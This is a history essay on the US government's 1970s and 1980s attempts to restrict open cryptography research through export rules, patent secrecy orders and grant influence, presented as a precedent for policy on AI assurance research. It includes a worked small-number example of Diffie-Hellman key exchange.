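# The 1970s and 1980s fight over restricting open academic cryptography research, and its use as a precedent for AI assurance

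## Cryptography before 1976, and why the NSA wanted new research kept secret

From 1975 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to limit what university researchers and private inventors could publish about cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers that keep messages secret or prove who sent them. The effort involved arms export law, secrecy orders on patents and influence over research grants. In 1981 a study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended a milder system in which researchers would voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication. The episode now serves as a precedent for AI assurance, the methods for showing that an AI system does what it should and fails safely. A government that worries that open research on AI assurance will help a rival's military is in roughly the position the NSA thought it was in.

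### A government monopoly

Until the 1970s, governments held nearly all the serious knowledge of codes, and they had guarded it for centuries. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) dates this secrecy to the Renaissance, when states set up offices to open other people's letters. Venice could put a cryptologist to death for betraying secrets. In 1723, the British House of Lords declared during a treason trial that it was not safe to question the government's decipherers about their methods. The Allies read much of Germany's enciphered military traffic in the Second World War and kept this secret for nearly thirty years.

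States had practical reasons for this secrecy. If a state explains how it broke a message, the other side learns how to keep it from breaking the next one. Even admitting that it broke a message may prompt the other side to change its cipher.

Secrecy was also easy, because hardly anyone outside government did the work. Businesses sometimes used codes, but Kahn, a journalist who had written the best-known history of the subject, found that they seem almost never to have broken a competitor's codes. A few hundred hobbyists outside the NSA solved puzzles with pencil and paper.

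Most of the people who made important inventions worked for the government, which could stop them from selling their work. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of his day, made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. Two were so secret that nobody filed a patent application. The government bought about $10 million worth of machines based on his ideas, and in 1956 Congress paid him $100,000 to compensate for the money he could not make elsewhere. This history comes from the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the fullest inquiry of the period into how far the government could control ideas it had not produced.

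President Truman created the NSA in October 1952 with a Top Secret memorandum that was still classified in 1980. The official manual of US government agencies did not mention the NSA until 1962, and no director testified to a congressional committee in public until 1975. The agency sometimes tried to keep material secret that was already public. In 1980 an associate editor of *Cryptologia*, a journal on the mathematics of codes, complained that the NSA had classified a Friedman paper after it had circulated freely around the world for thirty years. He added that an NSA director had personally asked the publisher of Kahn's history not to publish it, although Kahn had worked from public sources. The book came out anyway in 1967.

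The agency has two jobs. The first is signals intelligence, which means intercepting and reading foreign communications. This often requires cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers without being given the key. The second is communications security, the protection of the American government's own messages. The public has always heard much more about the first. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) points out that Kahn's history has fifty pages on the NSA's interception work and ten on its protective work.

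The NSA's two jobs, making codes and breaking them, conflict whenever a good cipher becomes widely available, because a cipher that protects an American bank will protect a foreign ministry equally well. Kahn thought the agency had fought over this internally while advising on the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher the government adopted for civilian use in 1977, with its codebreakers wanting a weak cipher and its codemakers a strong one.

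### Why banks and computer users needed codes

Cash machines were one reason. Each machine was connected by wire to the bank's central computer, and bank officers realised that a thief could tap the wire, learn what an approval looked like, and send a false one. The average machine held $20,000. Computer files raised the same worry on a larger scale, because a thief could copy them from a distant terminal without having to get into the room, as someone stealing paper files would.

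Telephone calls could also be intercepted. Since 1950 the phone companies had increasingly sent long-distance calls by microwave, through relay towers about 25 miles apart. Each tower leaked enough signal for someone five to ten miles away to listen in. A 1977 study for the White House, which Kahn cites, estimated that the equipment cost around $60,000. Finding the right call among thousands was harder, but computers could do it by reading the dialled numbers and recording only calls to those on a list. By 1979 it was public knowledge that the Soviet Union was intercepting American calls this way in bulk, reportedly including those of grain dealers while it was buying American grain.

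As a result, many people who had never needed ciphers now did. Cheap electronics had made good cipher machines affordable but had not solved the problem of delivering keys.

In a conventional cipher, the sender and receiver share a key, a secret number that controls both the scrambling and the unscrambling. Someone first has to get that key to both ends, by courier or registered mail. An army can manage this, but *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) explained why a business network cannot. Two firms that have never dealt with each other will not wait for a courier before their first conversation, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of users. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 users need 499,500 separate keys for every pair to be able to talk privately.

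### How two strangers can agree on a secret in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both at Stanford, proposed a way to agree on a secret key without a courier. Their paper founded public-key cryptography, methods that let two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The following example shows the whole mechanism with very small numbers. The two people are Alice and Bob, and an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

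1. Alice and Bob agree openly on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She raises 5 to the 6th power, which gives 15,625, divides by 23, and keeps only the remainder, 8. She sends Bob the 8.
3. Bob picks his own secret number, 15. He raises 5 to the 15th power, divides by 23, and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power of her secret, 6, and divides by 23. The remainder is 2.
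5. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of his secret, 15, and divides by 23. The remainder is also 2.

Alice and Bob now both have the number 2, which neither of them sent. Their numbers match because the order of the powers makes no difference. Alice has computed (5¹⁵)⁶ and Bob has computed (5⁶)¹⁵, and both equal 5⁹⁰. In general, with prime p, base g and secrets a and b, the shared key is the remainder when gᵃᵇ is divided by p. They can then use that key in an ordinary cipher.

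The eavesdropper has 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying 8 by 19 does not help, because that adds the two secrets, whereas Alice and Bob have in effect multiplied them. The eavesdropper needs one of the secrets, and finding Alice's means working out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime as small as 23, it takes seconds to solve. The successive powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so Alice's secret is 6.

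Large numbers change this because nobody has found a shortcut for going backward comparable to the one for going forward. To raise a number to the 18th power, you can square it four times to reach the 16th power, then multiply by the square you already have. That takes five multiplications instead of seventeen. The remainders jump around with no visible pattern, so an eavesdropper can't use a near miss to work out which way to go next.

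Diffie and Hellman calculated that for numbers 200 binary digits long, or about 60 decimal digits, Alice would need at most 400 multiplications for each of her steps. The eavesdropper would need about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or roughly 10³⁰. At a billion operations a second, that would take about 30 trillion years.

That estimate assumed that the best method known in 1976 for undoing the calculation was close to the best possible. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged that they had no proof of this, and that a fast enough method would break the system. Mathematicians later found faster methods. The approach is still used, but with larger primes, and the usual advice now is at least 2,048 binary digits.

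The paper's second, bolder idea was to give each user a pair of keys, a public one listed in a directory and a private one kept secret. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could read it. Used in reverse, the scheme would also provide an electronic signature, because a message that the public key unlocks can only have come from the holder of the private key. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman did not have a practical way to build this and described the problem as largely open. Others soon solved it with a method called RSA.

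None of this research came from classified work, although it emerged much later that British government cryptographers had secretly made the same discoveries a few years before. Mathematicians found the problems beautiful and began working on them. By 1979, Kahn wrote, there was for the first time an informal network of scientists outside government who could do sophisticated work on codes.

### What the NSA feared

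The NSA preferred secrecy in general, but it also had specific objections to open cryptography research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a staff paper for a National Academies panel, sets out three.

**The NSA feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break.** Any foreign ministry could read about a strong method published in an American journal. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, quotes the agency mathematician Robert Kibler, who raised this worry in a then-classified journal in 1979. Kibler expected somebody to use the new public-key methods to build better commercial devices than those on the market, which the agency's analysts already had trouble with. He thought the "surest hardship" would be a world better educated about codes.

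Some of that loss would have come even if the NSA had suppressed every academic paper. Kahn observed that cheap circuits had already put excellent cipher machines within reach of more countries, and that codebreaking was yielding less as a result. Modern machines also favoured the defender, because doubling a machine's capacity to encrypt appeared to square the number of trials the codebreaker had to make. But the papers could affect how quickly the loss came, and which countries could get strong ciphers without hiring good mathematicians.

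**Foreign governments might learn that the ciphers they already used were weak.** The NSA could read their traffic only because those ciphers had flaws. If a professor found the same flaws and published an attack, the governments would know to switch ciphers. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, warned in a 1979 speech that open research carried a clear risk that others would duplicate some of the agency's successes and that its targets would improve their codes in response.

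Kahn argued that governments change their codes far less often than the NSA thought, even after plain warnings. Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. The German navy kept its cipher systems through the war despite repeated suspicions that they had been broken. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to Moscow and named countries whose codes the agency was reading, and several of those countries kept using the same codes.

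This is good evidence that officials are complacent, but it does not fully answer the fear. In all three cases, the warning was only a claim that someone had broken the code, which officials could choose not to believe. A government's cryptographers, however, can quickly test a published attack on their own cipher. Kahn also conceded that more cautious nations do replace a system once they suspect it has been broken, and those may well be the nations whose messages are most worth reading.

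**Publication might expose principles used in American ciphers.** If the NSA had built a machine around some mathematical idea, and a professor independently found the idea and then a way to defeat it, encrypted American messages would be at risk even if nobody had leaked anything. Inman also named this risk and called it no less significant than the loss of foreign intelligence.

If this last fear came true, it would be much more expensive because code machines stayed in use for so long. According to Wallerstein, some of the encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was already designing codes and machines to last through 2030. A machine meant to last decades has to withstand everything anyone learns in that time. The agency also kept old equipment in use by modifying it gradually, which only works while outside knowledge advances slowly.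 Faster publication would mean replacing machines early instead of modifying them.

In 1980 the NSA still held patent secrecy orders on six inventions from the 1930s, four of them Friedman's. Inman told Congress that the work was brilliant and still deserved protection. It is hard to tell from the outside whether publishing it would still have been dangerous or the agency was keeping it secret out of habit.

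The NSA's fears were all coherent, but throughout the dispute outsiders had no way to judge how large the dangers were. At a House hearing in March 1980, Inman said there were documented cases in which publication in the United States had led to the loss of vital information. He said the House intelligence committee had seen these cases, but that he could not describe them.

### The case that secrecy was itself a danger

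Supporters of open research also made a security argument. If the private sector was exposed to thieves and foreign spies, a policy that kept good ciphers from it left part of the country undefended. Wallerstein describes an official worry that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by manipulating the data American business relied on, which he calls "data sabotage". Kahn similarly suggested that terrorists might inject false messages into the banks' transfer systems. Strong encryption and reliable ways to verify who had sent a message would be one defence, so excessive secrecy about codes could damage the national security it was supposed to protect.

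The executive branch accepted much of this. In February 1979 the White House directed officials to identify private information that would be useful to an adversary, such as crop forecasts or companies' negotiating strategies, and to encourage its owners to protect it. The Commerce Department got twenty experts and $2 million a year to help. Kahn believed this was the first time any government had offered the public advice on codes.

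Inman accepted some of this too. In the same speech in which he listed the dangers, he said that stopping all private work on codes would be a disservice to everyone, and that such work could improve cryptography for public and private users. He still wanted controls on a core of critical information. But a method strong enough to stop Soviet eavesdroppers from reading New York's financial traffic is, for the same reason, one the NSA would not want used abroad. The papers Inman wanted to control could easily be the ones businesses needed to protect themselves.

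### Three levers, and the stronger power the NSA lacked

No statute gave the NSA authority over private research on codes. Inman himself called the government's legal resources "sparse". What the agency had were three partial levers, all of which belonged formally to somebody else:

- **Export law.** The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) required a licence from the State Department to export arms and technical data about them, and the official list of arms included cipher devices.
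- **Patent secrecy.** Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order, forbidding an inventor to disclose what a patent application contained, whenever the head of a defence agency asked for one. An inventor who never applied for a patent was out of reach.
- **Grants.** The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds university research, paid for much of the academic work, and the NSA could try to influence what it funded.

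The government had much stronger control over information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to release. Ordinarily, information becomes classified when an official looks at a document and marks it secret. Under the 1946 Act, information in this category was secret from the moment it existed until an official released it. This doctrine is called "born classified". The phrase does not appear in the Act, but the Commission adopted the idea as its working assumption.

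It was unclear whether the law covered something a private citizen worked out alone. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission there was considerable indication that Congress had meant it to. He also admitted that the wording left room for doubt and suggested that Congress add "whatever the source or origin", but Congress did not. For years the Commission avoided the problem by writing secrecy requirements into its contracts. The government openly tested the law in March 1979, when it obtained a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. This was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. The case ended in a settlement in 1980.

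Even in the nuclear case, where the argument for secrecy was about as strong as it could be, the lack of publications revealed information. In April 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. Two years later the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov searched the foreign journals and found nothing on nuclear fission and nothing by the field's well-known physicists. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb without delay.

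Inman indicated in 1978 that the NSA would like authority over codes similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear data. The House Committee on Government Operations looked for an existing basis for such authority and reported "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. Creating that authority would have required defining the limits of cryptography, and George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that anyone could. Mathematicians who study which problems are hard for computers to solve may not be thinking about codes, but he told Kahn that turning one of their theorems into a cipher was trivial. Davida also told Congress that cheap microprocessors could turn an almost abstract idea into a working machine overnight. He meant this as a reason control would fail, though an NSA official could have taken it as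 a reason to want control more.

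## The 1977 letter to the engineers' institute and the use of arms export law against publication

Most people outside government first heard of the NSA's worries through a letter about arms exports. In July 1977 Joseph A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society he belonged to. The institute had published Diffie and Hellman's paper and planned to hold a symposium at Cornell University in October, where Hellman's group would present newer work. Meyer wrote that he had noticed the institute "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, a field that ITAR covered.

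Meyer named no authors but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), whose account draws on the recollections of Hellman and Inman, reports that Meyer raised the prospect of prosecution under the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, adds that he warned of severe criminal penalties if the institute did not get State Department licences before the symposium. Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, reporters at *Science*, then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

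Two of Meyer's three legal threats were weak. The atomic secrets law covered nuclear data, which the papers did not contain. The law against disclosing secrets about codes carried up to ten years in prison, but it applied to classified information, and nobody had classified the Stanford work. The third threat, based on arms export law, was stronger than most academics would have guessed.

### Stanford's lawyer and the Cornell symposium

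Hellman wrote a memo asking John Schwartz, Stanford University's lawyer, whether he and his students could go on publishing. He conceded that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses' need for strong codes had since changed the balance. He also explained that he had tried to stay out of the NSA's way by asking which areas of research to avoid, but the agency's staff would not tell him. They had an obvious reason to refuse, since a list of forbidden topics would have revealed the agency's interests, but their refusal left Hellman with no way to comply.

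Schwartz answered three days before the symposium. He thought that publishing cryptography research did not in itself break federal law. The only law the government might plausibly use was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the statute behind ITAR. If the Act was read broadly, a public talk about algorithms might count as exporting arms, though it was unclear whether such a prosecution would survive a First Amendment free-speech challenge. Schwartz noted that at least one person, Meyer, interpreted the law differently. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz also told him that Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

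Two of Hellman's students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, had work on the programme. Graduate students normally present their own research, but Schwartz advised against it. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university would have found it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would do more damage to a young researcher than to a tenured professor. Both students wanted to give the talks anyway at first, but after speaking to their families, they agreed to let Hellman do it. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while he presented their work.

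The institute kept the session on its programme despite Meyer's letter, and the symposium passed without incident. A footnote in ITAR put the burden of obtaining any government approval on the person or company seeking publication, so the institute could go ahead and leave most of the risk with its speakers.

The Stanford work still reached its audience. But because of the letter, two students did not give their talks, and a professor consulted a lawyer about the risk of prison before speaking at an academic conference. Pierce describes a chill over the whole event. Nobody can count the people who chose another topic, so this kind of harm is easy to ignore or exaggerate.

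At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the inventors of RSA had offered a copy of their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. *Scientific American* described the method in August 1977, and 7,000 requests came in. According to some accounts, MIT delayed the mailing while its lawyers studied the export rules. A Senate committee investigated a related allegation, that a university had removed published material from its library shelves, and found that no university had done so because of NSA pressure. That finding does not rule out a delay at MIT, which could have held the papers back on its own lawyers' advice without hearing from the NSA.

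### Did the NSA send the letter?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the agency, began its inquiry in late 1977 and released an unclassified summary in April 1978. It concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the institute, and that no NSA official had prompted him. It also found that the government had not harassed scientists, directly or indirectly. But it thought the vague regulations created uncertainty that was bad for creative scholarly work.

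The full study was classified, so the public could read the committee's conclusion but not check the evidence. Information released since then is mostly consistent with that conclusion. Meyer wrote the letter on Inman's first day as director, so it was probably not an initiative of the new leadership. Inman declined to discuss the matter when *Science* interviewed him in October 1978, but three months later he publicly endorsed the finding that Meyer had acted alone.

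However, an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, as quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, says of the Diffie-Hellman method that the agency "regarded the technique as classified", even though it acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. Meyer probably did write on his own, but he was probably also expressing what many of his NSA colleagues believed. The engineers who received the letter could not know which of these mattered more, because the NSA would not tell researchers what it objected to.

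### How an arms rule could reach a lecture

ITAR was written for trade in weapons, and the trade in code equipment that it governed was small. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, American exports of cryptographic devices came to $800,000 in fiscal 1978, nearly all of it voice scramblers. Getting from there to a mathematics paper takes four steps, using the rules as the committee set them out in 1980:

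1. **The list of arms included codes.** The US Munitions List covered cryptographic devices, and a separate category extended it to technical data about anything on the list.
2. **"Technical data" was very broad.** It meant any unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt for use, in designing, making or operating a listed item. It also took in any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of significant military use. A paper describing a new cipher could meet both definitions.
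3. **An "export" did not require a border.** Mailing data abroad was an export. So was disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States, and the rules specifically mentioned symposia.
4. **Every export needed a licence unless an exemption applied.** The State Department's Office of Munitions Control could refuse one whenever it thought the export inadvisable for world peace, national security or foreign policy.

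On this reading, a professor who explained an unpublished cipher to a seminar with one French student in it had exported arms data without a licence. If the professor applied for a licence, the Office of Munitions Control would first send the application to the NSA, which did the technical evaluations for cryptography.

ITAR exempted published information, such as anything on sale at newsstands, available by subscription or held in public libraries. But a paper was not yet published when its author sent it to the printer. A contractor for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency noticed that although information was exempt once someone had published it in the United States, the act of publishing it could itself be a violation. The footnote that made authors responsible for obtaining approval made this worse by implying that there was an approval to obtain.

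Under the 1976 Act, each violation could bring a fine of up to $100,000, two years in prison, or both. Prosecutors had to prove that the violation was wilful, which federal appeal courts took to mean that the defendant knew the export was unlawful. This requirement would normally protect a mathematician who had never heard of the Munitions List, but it gave less protection to anyone who had read Meyer's letter.

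In his January 1979 speech, Inman, the NSA's director, said he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptologic information within the United States or on exporting the resulting publications. He acknowledged that someone could read ITAR as requiring government review before domestic publication, and said the NSA had asked for a clarification. His speech publicly rejected the central claim of his own employee's letter, but the wording that had made the claim possible remained in place.

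In February 1980 the government used export law to restrict a scientific meeting. The Commerce Department ran a separate set of export rules, for goods with both civilian and military uses. Days before a conference in California on bubble memory, a new way of storing computer data, it told the organisers to disinvite Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The Chinese were already on their way. After the State Department objected, Commerce let them attend, on condition that every foreign scientist signed a pledge not to pass on unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc. An official said that, as he read the law, he would need a licence even for "chit-chat" about such data.

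Less than a month earlier, the same department had sent Congress a study that found little harm in publication. According to the study, reading about a technology rarely enables anyone to reproduce it, because the hardest part is production know-how that companies keep to themselves. This is a good argument for memory chips but a much weaker one for ciphers, because the published method is most of what a competent engineer needs to build one. An official could therefore have accepted the whole study and still thought cryptography was an exception.

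### The Justice Department finds the rules unconstitutional

The government's own lawyers had begun objecting nearly two years before the bubble memory episode. On 11 May 1978, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows, sent President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, an opinion titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. The office concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that scientists and mathematicians developed in the private sector.

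American law treats prior restraint with special suspicion because a licensing official can stop speech before the public hears it, simply by refusing a licence or never answering the application. To punish speech afterwards, the government has to convict the speaker in court, and by then the public has heard it. Courts may tolerate a licensing system only when it has tight rules and a quick route to a judge, and ITAR had neither. Its "world peace" criterion gave officials almost unlimited room to refuse, and the State Department could deny or revoke a licence without prior notice. The government did not have to go to court to defend a refusal.

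The office thought that a requirement to submit cryptographic information for review before publication might still be constitutional if the government added procedural safeguards and drew the guidelines precisely. Its opinion also covered only work done independently of government supervision or support. NSF grants funded much academic cryptography, so the opinion's main conclusion did not clearly apply to a typical professor's work.

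Researchers could not rely on the opinion in any case, because they did not know about it. Press treated it as confidential legal advice, and neither he nor the Justice Department released it. It became public only when a House subcommittee took testimony on it in February 1980, declared it a public document and printed it with its hearings. In mid-September 1980, the academics negotiating with the NSA over voluntary review still had not received copies. The House committee thought, reasonably, that the academics were entitled to a document the other side had had for more than two years.

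Inman told the subcommittee that the opinion was wrong. He said he was not a lawyer but did not think ITAR was unconstitutionally vague, and the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department agreed with him. He denied that the opinion bound his agency. He also conceded that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

Pierce also classes the opinion as internal and nonbinding, so a Justice Department prosecutor could in principle have ignored it. But even an unpublished opinion like this makes a test case less attractive to bring, because a defence lawyer could have asked why the department was enforcing a rule that its own constitutional experts had condemned.

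### The Edler decision and the department's reply

Inman's best authority was a court ruling from later in 1978, *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler had appealed against its conviction for exporting technical data on rocket and missile components without a licence, arguing that the First Amendment protected the data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, took the argument seriously but upheld the export controls by reading them narrowly, as covering only data significantly related to specific items on the Munitions List.

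Inman read *Edler* as holding that ITAR was not too vague. The Office of Legal Counsel considered the same decision and stood by its opinion in a letter of 29 August 1978. It accepted that *Edler* helped with questions about blueprints and similar data used to produce military equipment, but did not think the case settled what the government could do about cryptographic ideas or removed the need to re-examine the regulations.

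The office had the stronger argument. A firm that helps a foreign customer make missile parts sells information as part of the deal, while a professor who lectures on number theory sells nothing and may not know who will use the result. The narrow reading in *Edler* also weighed against applying ITAR to much academic work. Diffie and Hellman's paper set out a general method with no close connection to any particular machine. A paper on how to break a specific model of cipher machine would have been easier to restrict under the ruling, and the NSA had most reason to fear papers of that sort.

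Pierce, writing during the dispute, reached the same conclusion as the Justice Department through slightly different reasoning. He found ITAR invalid as applied to cryptography papers because it did not require court review. He concluded that a national security exception could not justify it, mainly because it was doubtful that Congress had ever authorised such restraints. He proposed that Congress pass a law allowing a limited review before publication. A critic of the rules and the government's lawyers thus agreed that some form of compulsory review might be lawful. Inman also wanted new powers, but no such law passed.

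In May 1980, a member of Congress introduced a bill that would have let the Secretary of Defense ban the publication of specified information about items on the Munitions List, to rule out any possibility of unauthorised export. The House committee considered it the most drastic proposal on cryptology before that Congress, and it did not become law. There would have been little need for the bill if ITAR had already worked the way Meyer claimed.

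### The clarification of February 1980

The State Department issued its promised clarification in a newsletter in February 1980. The department said that nobody needed approval to publish data within the United States, and that the footnote that had worried the journals did not require review before publication. Most basic scientific data and theoretical research also fell outside the licensing rules.

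The department was stricter about talks. It reminded the public that academic presentations, and even informal discussions, required its prior approval if they disclosed technical data to foreign nationals. A researcher could therefore publish a new cipher in a journal that foreign governments read, but needed a licence to describe it beforehand to an audience that included even one foreign national. Once the journal came out, the researcher could describe it to anyone.

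The newsletter also distinguished theory from application. General mathematics needed no licence, but algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application" did. Whether a result needed a licence therefore depended partly on what its author claimed for it. A theorem about prime numbers might need none until someone added that it made a good cipher. Public-key cryptography consisted largely of noticing that old mathematics made good ciphers, so work in the field often combined exempt mathematics with a controlled application.

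The department offered quick opinions to any researcher who was unsure. By September 1980 it had issued no licences that year for cryptologic technical data, and it knew of no significant comment on the newsletter. It had sent the newsletter to its usual list of about 1,200 registered manufacturers and exporters, which probably included few mathematicians. The House committee thought the newsletter clarified little.

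### *The Progressive*, the nearest thing to a court test

No court in these years ruled on whether ITAR could stop a cryptography paper. The closest comparison is the government's 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The case therefore raised the issue that mattered to cryptographers, whether the government could suppress technical information that a private citizen had worked out independently.

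In the leading precedent, the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret official history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. But in March 1979 the trial judge, Robert Warren, granted an injunction against *The Progressive*. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were history, while Morland was describing a working weapon. The Atomic Energy Act also allowed the government to seek injunctions against disclosing nuclear data, whereas no statute had authorised one against the newspapers in 1971. Warren recognised that he might be wrong either way, but he thought a mistake in the government's favour would be much easier to repair than one in the magazine's favour, which could contribute to nuclear war.

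The magazine appealed, and the government cited *Edler* as evidence that courts had upheld prior restraints on technical data. The appeal court did not have to decide the case, because the government gave up the injunction in September 1979 after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. Morland's article appeared that November.

The NSA could take some encouragement from Warren's ruling, since a federal judge had accepted that independently derived ideas could be dangerous enough to suppress. But Warren had relied on a statute authorising the injunction and on the danger of thermonuclear war. No such statute covered papers on codes, and losing access to a foreign government's messages, however damaging, was a far smaller harm. The injunction had also failed to keep the information secret, because it bound one magazine for six months while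 other people worked out the same thing from the same kinds of sources.

Judges also had some reason to be sceptical of the NSA in particular. The House committee retold a story from Ben Bagdikian, who had worked on the *Washington Post*'s defence in the Pentagon Papers litigation. The government offered an appeal judge one example so sensitive that he could see it only in his chambers. It was a message from the NSA's director enclosing a decoded North Vietnamese order from 1964, and publishing it would supposedly cost American lives. A *Post* reporter then found the same text in a volume of Senate hearings he had brought with him, which the government had already published.

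The NSA's other claims may still have been true, and Inman may well have had real cases of damage to show the intelligence committees. But this example shows why a court would want to test such claims, and why a licensing system that kept them from judges was hard to defend.

### The 1984 revision and the Bernstein case

The State Department proposed new wording for ITAR in December 1980, and over the next few years the Office of Legal Counsel explained why it was still too broad. In its July 1981 opinion, *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the Office accepted that the government could license exporters who arranged to help foreign enterprises acquire or use technology, as in *Edler*. It objected to requiring a licence from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends, merely because a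 listener might take the information abroad, where someone might use it to make arms. Only special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security, could justify that requirement.

A later draft excluded published information and general mathematics from the definition of technical data and, under certain conditions, let universities share unclassified data with their full-time foreign employees. In *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the office called these changes an improvement but found that the first mostly relocated existing exemptions. The second did not cover disclosures to foreign students, part-time staff or seminar visitors. The office again advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself rather than wait for the courts to do so.

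The courts did not get involved for another decade, and by then the dispute was about software rather than papers. In the 1990s the State Department ruled that a disk of encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, was a defence article, although it had allowed the export of a textbook containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued. He won in the trial court, and the government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, with largely the same policy. On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit also ruled for him. Judge Fletcher's majority opinion held that the rules amounted to a licensing scheme for publication that burdened scientific expression and gave officials boundless discretion. The Office of Legal Counsel had told the White House something close to this in 1978. The court then withdrew the decision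 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein was still challenging the revised rules in 2002, and the trial court dismissed the case the next year without deciding whether they were constitutional. As a result, no appeal court gave a final answer to the question Meyer raised in 1977.

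## Secrecy orders on private inventions, 1978 to 1987

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a much clearer power over private research than export law did, although only over people who applied for patents. The Act avoided the question, raised by export law, of whether a lecture counted as an arms export.

Congress first allowed patent secrecy in 1917, for use in wartime. In 1940 it dropped the requirement that the country be at war, and in the 1951 Act it extended the power into peacetime without explaining why this was needed. An order normally lapsed after a year unless the agency renewed it, but an order issued during a national emergency lasted until six months after the emergency ended. President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it did not formally end until September 1978, so for 27 years agencies did not have to renew their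 orders. The House Committee on Government Operations described one case in which the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing aircraft tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in place until 1975.

There were 8,293 secrecy orders in force at the end of 1944, 6,149 at the end of 1958, and still 4,109 at the start of 1978. When the emergency ended and agencies finally had to review their old orders, they renewed about 3,300.

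### From patent application to secrecy order

The process had three steps:

1. **Screening.** Patent Office examiners with security clearances checked every application against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supplied. In fiscal 1979 they looked at 107,409 applications and passed 4,829 to the agencies.
2. **The agency's opinion.** The head of the agency had to form the opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Act did not require evidence for that opinion, and in practice agency heads had delegated the decision far down the ranks.
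3. **The order.** The Patent Office then issued the order and withheld the patent. One of its officials told the House committee that its role was "basically ministerial". It could point out that someone had already published the invention, and in 1979 agencies withdrew 15 orders after it did so, but it could not refuse.

The Patent Office issued 243 secrecy orders in fiscal 1979. Two hundred covered applications already marked classified when they arrived, generally from the government or its contractors. The other 43 covered unmarked applications, including those from inventors who had never dealt with classified work. The military's patent board called these inventors "John Does".

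*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) enclosed the standard secrecy order form. The order barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, or any important unpublished detail of it, to anyone who did not already know about it. If he had already told an American, he had to warn that person about the order and the penalties. If he had told a foreigner, he could say nothing more to that person and had to report their name and address to the Patent Office. A separate permit let him discuss the invention with federal officials who were officially concerned with the subject, and with a minimum number of trusted people developing it for the government.

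Breaking an order could bring a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both, and the inventor could also lose the patent application. The Patent Office held that the order still covered the idea even if the inventor gave up on the patent.

### Appeals and compensation

An inventor could appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce, but only after asking for the order to be lifted and being refused. Three appeals had reached the Commerce Department since 1958. In each case the order ended before the Secretary could rule, so by 1980 no Secretary had decided an appeal.

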